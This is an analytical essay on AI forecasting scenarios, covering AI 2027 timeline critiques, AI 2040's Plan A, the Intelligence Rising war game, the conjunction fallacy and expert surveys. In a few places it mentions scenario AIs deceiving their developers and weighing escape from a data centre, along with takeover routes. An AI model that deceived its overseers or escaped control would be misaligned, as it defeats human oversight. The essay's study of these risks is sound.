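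Critics objected that this assumption largely determines the answer. If each doubling is faster than the last, how capable AI is today makes little difference. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of about 4,000 hours, or two working years. An AI that starts with a horizon of one hour needs 12 doublings, which take 36 months. An AI that starts at 3.5 seconds needs 22, but these take only 45 months. If every doubling took five months, the first AI would need five years and the second more than nine.

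There are reasons to expect the doublings to get shorter. Better AI speeds up AI research, and a worker who can manage a six-month project may need few new skills to manage a year-long one. But we can't tell from these reasons whether the right figure is 10 per cent, 2 per cent or something else, and the date depends heavily on that figure.

The forecasters replied that the criticism did not overturn their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They apologised for quietly updating their published forecast, and later conceded that corrections might move their median significantly. They also called their forecast the best in the world and challenged critics to produce a better one. This argument is weak because the best available model can still be too poor to support a date.

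Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. In December the group published its new AI Futures Model. By January 2026 Lifland's median was the start of 2035, and Kokotajlo's was December 2030.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers reported these changes misleadingly by comparing the old most likely year with the new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of two to three years. The post reconstructs his earlier medians as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Anyone planning around one of these dates should allow for similar changes.

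The criticism weakens the case for the date more than the rest of the story. If AI automates coding in 2032, a company could still discover that its best system is deceiving it while a rival is close behind. But other details would have to change, such as who is president and how much of the world's computing power China has.

### What the detail is for

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific sequence of events is useful even if that sequence is unlikely.

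A detailed story exposes missing steps. Someone who writes only that "a misaligned AI takes over" doesn't have to explain why it stays in its data centre once it is able to escape. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 stays because OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor, and an escape might ruin that opportunity. *AI 2027* also lists reasons why an AI might try to escape anyway. Readers who disagree with the explanation can argue about something specific, such as how OpenBrain would respond to a failed attempt.

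Detail also makes claims easier to check. AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI agents would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores about 70 per cent. Readers could compare that prediction with actual scores within months, which they couldn't do with a general claim that AI will soon become much better at using computers.

But readers can't easily tell which details matter. In the story, the US Department of Defense hires OpenBrain under a particular type of contract. The authors explain in a footnote that they were not at all confident about the type and chose one to be concrete. In the story itself, such a guess reads just like a carefully extrapolated trend. A planner can sort the details by asking what would change if each one were wrong. A different type of contract would change almost nothing, but much of the plot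 would disappear if OpenBrain's researchers never caught Agent-4.

### AI 2040, a plan in the form of a story

In July 2026 an overlapping team applied the same method to a recommendation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", which it hopes governments will adopt but doesn't expect them to. It does predict what would follow if they did. That makes it a normative scenario with a conditional forecast inside it. The main steps are:

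1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence.
2. All AI research becomes public, so that countries can see what others are doing and enforce limits.
3. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and no company or country has a decisive lead.
4. Governments deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each side could destroy the other's AI data centres if the deal failed.
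5. Companies in several countries improve their systems slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

In this story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. Thomas Larsen, the first author listed, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The extra time is meant to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, and to let governments deal with job losses and stop a few companies or countries from gaining too much power.

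The plan in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is slow only in relative terms. In its economic model for the 2030s, average real wealth grows about 200-fold over the decade, or 70 per cent a year, despite strict limits on AI and robot production. Governments would therefore still have to cope with economic change far faster than any in history.

In a comment on the announcement, a reader, Csaba Tóth, criticizes the story's politics in detail. He objects that the story depends on American leaders adopting the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, including its view that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. He also asks why the government never takes over the AI companies, when voters dislike them, the legal powers exist, and presidential candidates in the story are already competing to propose dramatic measures. He doubts that the United States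 could make such a deal with China and still leave superintelligence to private firms.

When people doubt that the agreement will happen, the AI Futures Project generally replies that it recommends the agreement and does not predict it. That reply is fair, but it doesn't address nationalisation, which could result from the same public pressure that makes the deal possible. If governments owned the companies, they would be more tempted to keep secrets, and total openness would be harder to obtain.

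Another objection is that a country might cheat. The project has published supplements on verification and on covert AI projects, and argues that openness would allow countries to enforce the limits. It also asks critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans, not with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. It argues that most policy proposals look less convincing once their supporters try to write a detailed story in which the proposal succeeds, a test it calls "scenario scrutiny".

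The test is limited when authors apply it to their own plan, because they decide how China responds, how well inspections work and how voters react to the costs. In a role-playing game, other people make some of these decisions.

### A session of Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising from a free-form exercise first tried in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or four to five hours each.

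A typical game has eight to twelve players in four teams. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn goes as follows:

1. The teams negotiate and choose their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each may take up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty, poaching researchers or launching a cyberattack, and also decides how to invest in AI research.
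2. A team can keep either kind of decision secret from its rivals.
3. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves together, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.
4. Research moves AI up a "technology tree" of increasingly advanced systems, and new uses of AI cause problems that the players may try to solve.

"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the tree and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be a single goal-driven AGI or a collection of specialised services like those Drexler expects. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

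The facilitators repeatedly saw companies tell governments that safety was important, then neglect it as they neared the end of the race. Teams also stole one another's research and secretly broke treaties. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and a single unsafe system was enough to spoil the outcome. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, largely to gain control of chip production. A government that was losing the race sometimes attacked to prevent its rival from deploying the technology.

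Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, and came most easily when the players began building trust early. Agreements made in a hurry near the end usually failed to satisfy both governments, and often somebody broke them. This is a reason to worry about Plan A, whose agreement comes only a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, but it also supports the plan's emphasis on verification.

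No team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew a lot about AI risk, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Competitive pressure may be a better one, but a game also makes caution less attractive than it would be in reality, because a bad dice roll harms no one and players who have spent an afternoon building an AI probably want to find out what it does.

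### What a game can and cannot show

Games are good at showing how one side might react to another. Whoever writes a storyline knows what every character is planning, but players have to guess and are sometimes wrong. One team's precaution may look to its rival like preparation for an attack. In Intelligence Rising, teams were often surprised late in the game to learn that someone had stolen the AI they had spent hours developing. This can show a company that a safety plan without good security has a serious gap.

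The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which players take the parts of governments, AI companies and AI systems. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* draw on the players' reactions. This makes the storylines less dependent on their authors' imagination, but the exercises and the stories are not independent evidence, because the same group runs the games and decides what to learn from them.

How often an outcome occurs in a game is weak evidence of how likely it is in the world. Finding no safety delay in any of the 43 games is no basis for calculating how rare such delays are in real AI races, because most of the players came from groups that had arranged to take part, and the organisers wrote the rules and decided how each move turned out. The calculation would put the rate below 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it assumes that the games are independent samples of real races.

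Some of the findings follow partly from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so governments predictably struggled to keep up in most games. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, to show players how rapid change might feel. To their chagrin, real progress turned out closer to the game's speed than to their own expectations. But the game gave no leading role to start-ups, some of which went on to build the most advanced systems.

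A game's results depend as much on its players as on its rules. The players in these games were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that teams playing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. This shows how the players imagined Chinese leaders, but it is very weak evidence of how those leaders would behave. Players also often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to dominate the future. They may have been right, or they may have kept a plausible future out of the games.

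The evidence also depends on memory, because facilitators completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Three people who had designed and run the game then compared their recollections and helped write the paper. An independent colleague organised this process, and the researchers acknowledge its limits.

Organisers could learn more from games by changing one condition at a time. For example, half the groups could begin with a working inspection agreement and half without one, with the same rules and similar players. If players with the agreement attacked each other less often, that would be evidence that inspections reduce conflict within the game. Other organisers could then repeat the comparison with their own rules and players from other countries, including China.

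## Can probabilities be attached to scenarios?

The probability depends partly on whether all the events in a scenario must happen or any one of them is enough. If a scenario needs ten events, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, even though each step is likely. If any of five independent events could bring about the same outcome, and each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, so several unlikely routes can add up to a serious risk.

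### Steps and routes

Every detailed storyline is a conjunction, so all its parts have to come true. For the race ending of *AI 2027* to happen as written, a company has to automate coding, train a misaligned system, notice the danger and continue anyway, all within a year. The broader claim that AI will somehow cause a catastrophe is a disjunction, which is true if any one route leads there. Sotala's list of routes supports this kind of claim. Doubts about the date or the committee's vote count heavily against the story in *AI 2027*, but much less against the broader claim.

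Some general arguments about AI risk also multiply the probabilities of successive steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave probabilities for six claims, each of which assumes the ones before it. He gave 65 per cent to the first, that by 2070 people will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, and 95 per cent to the last, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. The product of all six was about 5 per cent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

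Yudkowsky calls one danger of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who split an event into many stages tend to give the later ones too low a probability, because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. They also forget routes that skip a stage. The same arithmetic can make survival look like the 11 per cent outcome, if someone lists ten things that must go right for humanity to survive. Both calculations assume that the outcome needs every step, and that assumption should be checked before trusting either. Cappelen and colleagues instead treat survival as an outcome that can be reached by several routes.

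If a takeover story has ten steps, each given an 80 per cent chance, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A reader who estimates each step separately and then multiplies is treating the steps as independent. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control, and that each step is 95 per cent likely if it is and 65 per cent likely if it isn't. Each step is still 80 per cent likely overall, but the chance of all ten is about 31 per cent.

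With routes, a shared cause instead lowers the chance that at least one occurs. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, and each of the five routes has a 20 per cent chance if it is and no chance if it isn't. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to about 34 per cent. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest totals that any pattern of correlation allows.

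| | Independent | Shared cause | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ten steps, each 80% likely | 11% | 31% | 0–80% |
| At least one of five routes, each 10% likely | 41% | 34% | 10–50% |

### The conjunction fallacy

Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. Yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable. In a 1983 article, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. About 85 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

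Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57 per cent still made the error, so this ambiguity explains only part of the result.

They tried a similar test on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times the 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

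No expert contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case its estimate was too low. A takeover story may remind readers of a route they had overlooked, which is a good reason to raise their estimate of takeover in general, but it may also make that route seem likelier than it is. Readers can check themselves by estimating the probability of both that route and takeover in general, and making sure that the general figure is higher.

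Thinking in frequencies also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave the second group a higher figure. When the researchers asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent gave the second group a higher figure. A planner could imagine 100 futures, count those in which AI progress takes off, and then count how many of those also contain a hidden misaligned system.

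### Three attempts to attach numbers

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and published a summary the following year. Of the 135 people they invited, 75 responded. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had happened. The scenarios were a rapid takeover by a single superintelligence, the two parts of "What Failure Looks Like", a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

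The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Individual answers varied widely, so the similar medians do not show agreement that the five are about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Almost two-thirds of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

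These figures compare routes to a catastrophe but don't measure how likely one is. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* also notes that the survey covered people already working on AI safety and governance, unlike earlier surveys of AI experts in general. The most useful result for anyone writing a catalogue may be the 20 per cent for "other scenarios", because nobody had published descriptions of most of the ones respondents mentioned.

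An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 when they expected five scenarios to occur. It received 164 complete responses from 406 invitations. The scenarios were defined by the share of paid human work that AI could do at least as well as a typical human. In three of them, many specialised systems could together do 50, 90 or 99 per cent of tasks. In the other two, a single broadly capable system could do 90 or 99 per cent.

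| Scenario | Median years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Specialised systems, 50% of tasks | 10 |
| Specialised systems, 90% of tasks | 25 |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 32.5 |
| Specialised systems, 99% of tasks | 50 |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 50 |

These scenarios are nested, since AI that can do 99 per cent of tasks can also do 90 per cent. Their probabilities therefore don't have to add up to 100 per cent, but a harder scenario should never have an earlier forecast date than an easier one it includes. The median dates follow this rule, but the mean date for one broad system doing 90 per cent of tasks is about five years earlier than the mean for AI systems collectively doing the same. This may be a conjunction error, or it may arise because Gruetzemacher and colleagues left "never" answers out of the means, and the two questions had different numbers of these.

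The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to assign probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), it regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate prediction records. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, a strong collaborator in the moderate one, and better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, the institute asked how likely these scenarios were. In the latest waves, it mostly asks respondents to forecast other things assuming one of the scenarios happens.

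*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures. They come from a separate survey, with very similar scenarios, that collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. The table gives average answers from both surveys. Two of the moderate figures, for LEAP experts and superforecasters, were calculated by subtraction.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
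|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, noticed that LEAP had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose a panel member gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. If she expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent to choose it if it doesn't, her best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is 32 per cent. The institute corrected its report.

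Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario assumes too much progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that respondents had no option for less. Other panel members thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied to Bouchard that people only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers slower futures. He added that he wouldn't use this question to judge extreme possibilities. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 38.6 per cent for "slow" stands for a near-standstill.

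### Should scenarios carry numbers at all?

Climate researchers argued about this two decades earlier. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It declined to give probabilities and called all 40 equally sound. The following year the IPCC used such scenarios to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by 2100, without saying which part of that range was more likely.

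The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers can't judge a risk without knowing its probability. He argued that if the experts refused to estimate it, users would do so with less knowledge. He also showed that the estimated chance of severe warming varied considerably depending on which scenarios and climate models he combined, even if each counted equally.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied that natural scientists can derive probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can do this for the social and political choices that determine emissions. They feared that expert guesses would make the uncertainty seem smaller than it was. Schneider continued the argument in *Climatic Change* in 2002. By then the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper had done what he predicted, giving the IPCC scenarios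 equal weight and calculating a 90 per cent range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C for warming.

The next set of climate scenarios had a similar problem. RCP8.5, published in 2011, had the highest emissions of four pathways and was the only one without any climate policy. Many researchers called it "business as usual", a phrase its developers had also used, and readers took this to mean the most likely future. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading because the pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They called such high emissions very unlikely and urged scenario developers to provide likelihoods. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 per cent of RCP8.5, and that it remained useful for planning up to 2050.

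Schneider was right that leaving out numbers would not stop readers from weighting the scenarios. But Hausfather and Peters could draw on years of evidence about energy prices and policies that nobody had in 2000. Their assessment shows that experts can sometimes judge a scenario unlikely, but it does not show that they could have done so when the first scenarios came out.

### What readers do without numbers, and with them

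The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. It also says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will combine elements of several and may move from one to another. This is a good reason not to divide a probability of 100 per cent among them.

But a reader who treats all five as equally likely will put the chance of a slowdown in AI progress at 40 per cent, continued progress at 40 per cent and a take-off at 20 per cent, because the office wrote two scenarios for each of the first two and one for the third. If the office added a second take-off scenario with good security, the same reader would raise the chance of a take-off to 33 per cent without learning anything about AI. Using the OECD's four scenarios, this reader would give a stall in progress a 25 per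 cent chance, although the UK set doesn't include one. An explicit warning against equal weights would help, but readers would still need something to use instead.

Published probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Bouchard describes a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. It was one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Differences in wording will probably matter less for more familiar events, but readers can't tell from a precise figure alone how much the wording affected it.

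Small samples are another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (about 3 per cent) completed the survey, partly because it took about eight hours. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers to better match the people they had invited, but this can't correct for every difference between those who answered and those who didn't. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute wrote four scenarios for 2030 and added forecasts from a workshop. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

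Numbers also go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert expected the best AI to solve 33 per cent of problems on a difficult coding test by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI back to the end of 2030, but by November 2026 he was saying that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important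 data. All the surveys cited above came earlier, so their respondents might answer differently today.

### Ranges

A scenario's probability can be given as a range instead of a single number, to show how much experts disagree. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between 7 and 20 per cent. The middle half of AI experts gave slow progress between 16.5 and 60 per cent.

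A range is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a contingency plan costs £10 million and would save £200 million if AI progress were rapid. The plan is worth funding if the chance of rapid progress is above 5 per cent, so people at both ends of the economists' range can agree to fund it. If the plan cost £30 million, the break-even point would be 15 per cent, and they would have to settle their disagreement or find a cheaper plan. The range still excludes half of the economists' estimates, and all of the estimates could be wrong.

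### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens. Writers can use it to work out what a scenario implies without first deciding how likely the scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* give such forecasts from LEAP's ninth and tenth waves. The figures below are the median expert's.

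| Outcome | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

A reader can combine such conditional forecasts with their own probabilities for the scenarios by multiplying each probability by the matching forecast and adding the results. In a simplified example without moderate progress, someone who gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance would get a catastrophe risk of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8 per cent. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance would get 6 per cent. The second person's probability of rapid progress is five times as high, but their estimate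 of the risk is only about twice as high.

Conditional forecasts can also show where experts disagree. Karger and colleagues found that long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because forecasters disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Much of that disagreement would therefore remain even if they agreed on the probabilities of the three scenarios.

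According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median LEAP expert's middle estimate for AGI is 2050, assuming that most panel members agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert gives that condition an 80 per cent chance, so the two answers together imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Readers can easily miss the condition and take the chance to be 50 per cent.

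A conditional forecast can reflect correlation rather than causation, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls a known flaw. For example, serious AI accidents might be more common in futures where governments pass strict laws, because accidents persuade governments to pass them. A minister who took that forecast as advice would wrongly conclude that the laws cause accidents. To avoid this, forecasters have to ask what would happen if a government passed the law for some unrelated reason.

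These forecasts are also harder to score, because observers can check only the ones whose condition comes true. If AI progress turns out to be slow, nobody will learn whether the forecasts for rapid progress were any good.

Conditional forecasts are most useful when planners can observe or influence the condition. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, because officials can't judge from a single 20 per cent estimate whether a policy would make an event less likely. In a small pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI progress would become if AI systems achieved certain results in tests of research ability. Planners could look up such forecasts when a system achieves a similar result.

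### Probabilities for broad classes

A detailed story has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, so it makes more sense to give a probability to a class of similar futures. The UK's three trajectories for AI progress (slowed, continued or taken off) are better suited to this than its five stories, because they come much closer to covering every possibility without overlapping.

LEAP's eighth wave used broader classes, based on how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that its impact would resemble a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave 24 per cent to a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and 11 per cent to an effect comparable to the rise of humans, which leaves 30 per cent for anything smaller. A government can use such probabilities to help decide how much to spend on preparing for large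 changes in general, but not whether to prepare for unemployment or a misaligned AI.

More specific classes often overlap. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The same disaster could easily count as both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the 18 probabilities can't be combined as if the risks were independent. Doing so, with a 10 per cent chance for each, would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

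LEAP's ninth wave suggests a much lower total for a similar class of events. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16 per cent chance by 2031. The MIT study also counted damage to democracy and privacy, which may explain part of the gap. The rest must come from heavy overlap between the study's categories or from disagreement between the two panels about how dangerous the next few years will be.

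## Does working with scenarios improve judgement?

A scenario without a probability can still be useful if it helps people judge better. Psychologists and management researchers have tested this, mostly with students and managers thinking about subjects such as elections, fisheries, freight and house prices. In their experiments, scenarios often changed what people expected and chose, but there is much less evidence that the new judgements were more accurate or led to better results. None of the experiments described here used AI scenarios, so applying their findings to AI is extrapolation.

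### What counts as better judgement?

Researchers have measured several kinds of improvement, and success on one does not imply success on the next.

| Outcome | What it means | Why the next need not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Wider ranges | People put their low and high estimates further apart | They may feel just as sure of their main forecast |
| Less overconfidence | People become less certain where they had been too certain | They may overshoot and become too unsure |
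| Better calibration | Events that people call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time | The decision may be the same at 60 per cent as at 70 |
| Different choices | People pick another option | The old option may have been better |
| Better results | The organisation does better than it otherwise would have | – |

Suppose a forecaster gives ranges that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. If they contain it only 60 per cent of the time, she is overconfident and wider ranges would help. If they already contain it 90 per cent of the time, widening them makes her forecasts worse.

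The interval score penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the true value. For a 90 per cent range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the range. Lower scores are better. If the true value is 50, a range of 40 to 48 scores 8 + 20 × 2 = 48, a range of 30 to 60 scores 30, and a range of 0 to 100 scores 100. A researcher who measured improvement only by how much the ranges widened would rate the range of 0 to 100 best, although it has the worst score.

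### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did, though they had learned nothing new about either candidate. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained a hypothetical event, and attributed it to the causes people thought of. Carroll's simpler explanation was that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily.

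In 1982 the psychologist Larry Gregory and his colleagues asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and in each case they came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The effect can extend to behaviour, as homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Other experiments suggest that repeated imagining strengthens the effect, so people who read many versions of the same takeover story may come to overestimate its likelihood.

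Experts can also misjudge probabilities when they work with scenarios. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. When they broke broad possibilities down into specific ones and judged each separately, the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100 per cent.

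For example, an expert might first give Quebec a 20 per cent chance of leaving Canada and an 80 per cent chance of staying. She then considers three separate routes to independence and gives each 15 per cent. If only one of them can happen, these add up to a 45 per cent chance of independence. Unless she also lowers her figure for staying, her total is 125 per cent. She may have been right to raise her first estimate if she had overlooked one of the routes, but 45 per cent for leaving and 80 per cent for staying can't both be right.

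Tetlock found that working through scenarios raised the probability estimates of open-minded experts, whom he calls "foxes", more than those of "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but their estimates rose more because they were readier to take each new possibility seriously. A scenario catalogue may therefore mislead open-minded readers most easily.

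### Do scenarios make people less confident?

In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a management researcher who had worked at Shell, published what became the best-known evidence that working with scenarios improves judgement. He asked business students to forecast quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's market share, and to give a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value. They gave wider ranges after a scenario exercise, but the study had no control group, so thinking about the question a second time may have been enough to widen them.

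Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates made forecasts 50 years ahead for quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. This may be partly because the students knew less about these subjects than Schoemaker's did about theirs, and a scenario probably feels more informative to someone who knows little about the subject.

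Schoemaker suggested that scenarios widen ranges through the conjunction fallacy, with one error offsetting another, because a detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more probable. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment that failed to reproduce his findings. Schoemaker objected that the paper misrepresented the earlier research. In their reply, Derbyshire and colleagues agree that he never tested the explanation directly and say that no single experiment, including theirs, can settle the matter. One failure under a different procedure is weak evidence against an effect. But there are at least 23 methods of building scenarios, and an effect that appears with only one of them is of little help to people who use the others.

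The largest test with working experts is by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran workshops for three American transport agencies that wanted advice on what to build over the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each of them:

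1. gave recommendations before seeing any scenario;
2. read one of three or four scenarios, assigned at random within each type of organisation, and discussed it for a morning with others who had read it;
3. gave recommendations again;
4. spent the afternoon comparing how the investments fared in all the scenarios, and then gave a final set.

By the end of the day, experts had changed 55 per cent of their judgements in the first workshop and 69 per cent in the second, counting changes in either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Average confidence in the second workshop rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, because the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios may not cure overconfidence.

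Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Schoemaker's, because he measured how precisely people thought they could forecast a quantity, while the transport experts rated their confidence in a recommendation. A planner could become much less sure how much cargo a port will handle in 2040 and remain just as sure that the port needs a new rail link.

### Contrasting scenarios and surprising values

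Reading several contrasting scenarios, which is usually recommended so that no single one dominates, can make people's forecasts more extreme. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports an experiment in which people made forecasts based on one scenario, and some of them also saw a second scenario with the opposite outlook. The second should not have affected what people inferred from the first, because each described a separate future. But people who saw both made forecasts that were more extreme in the direction of the first scenario, and they were more confident in them. Reading Slow Burn and Take-Off together, from the UK government's 2026 set, might likewise make each seem more extreme than it would alone.

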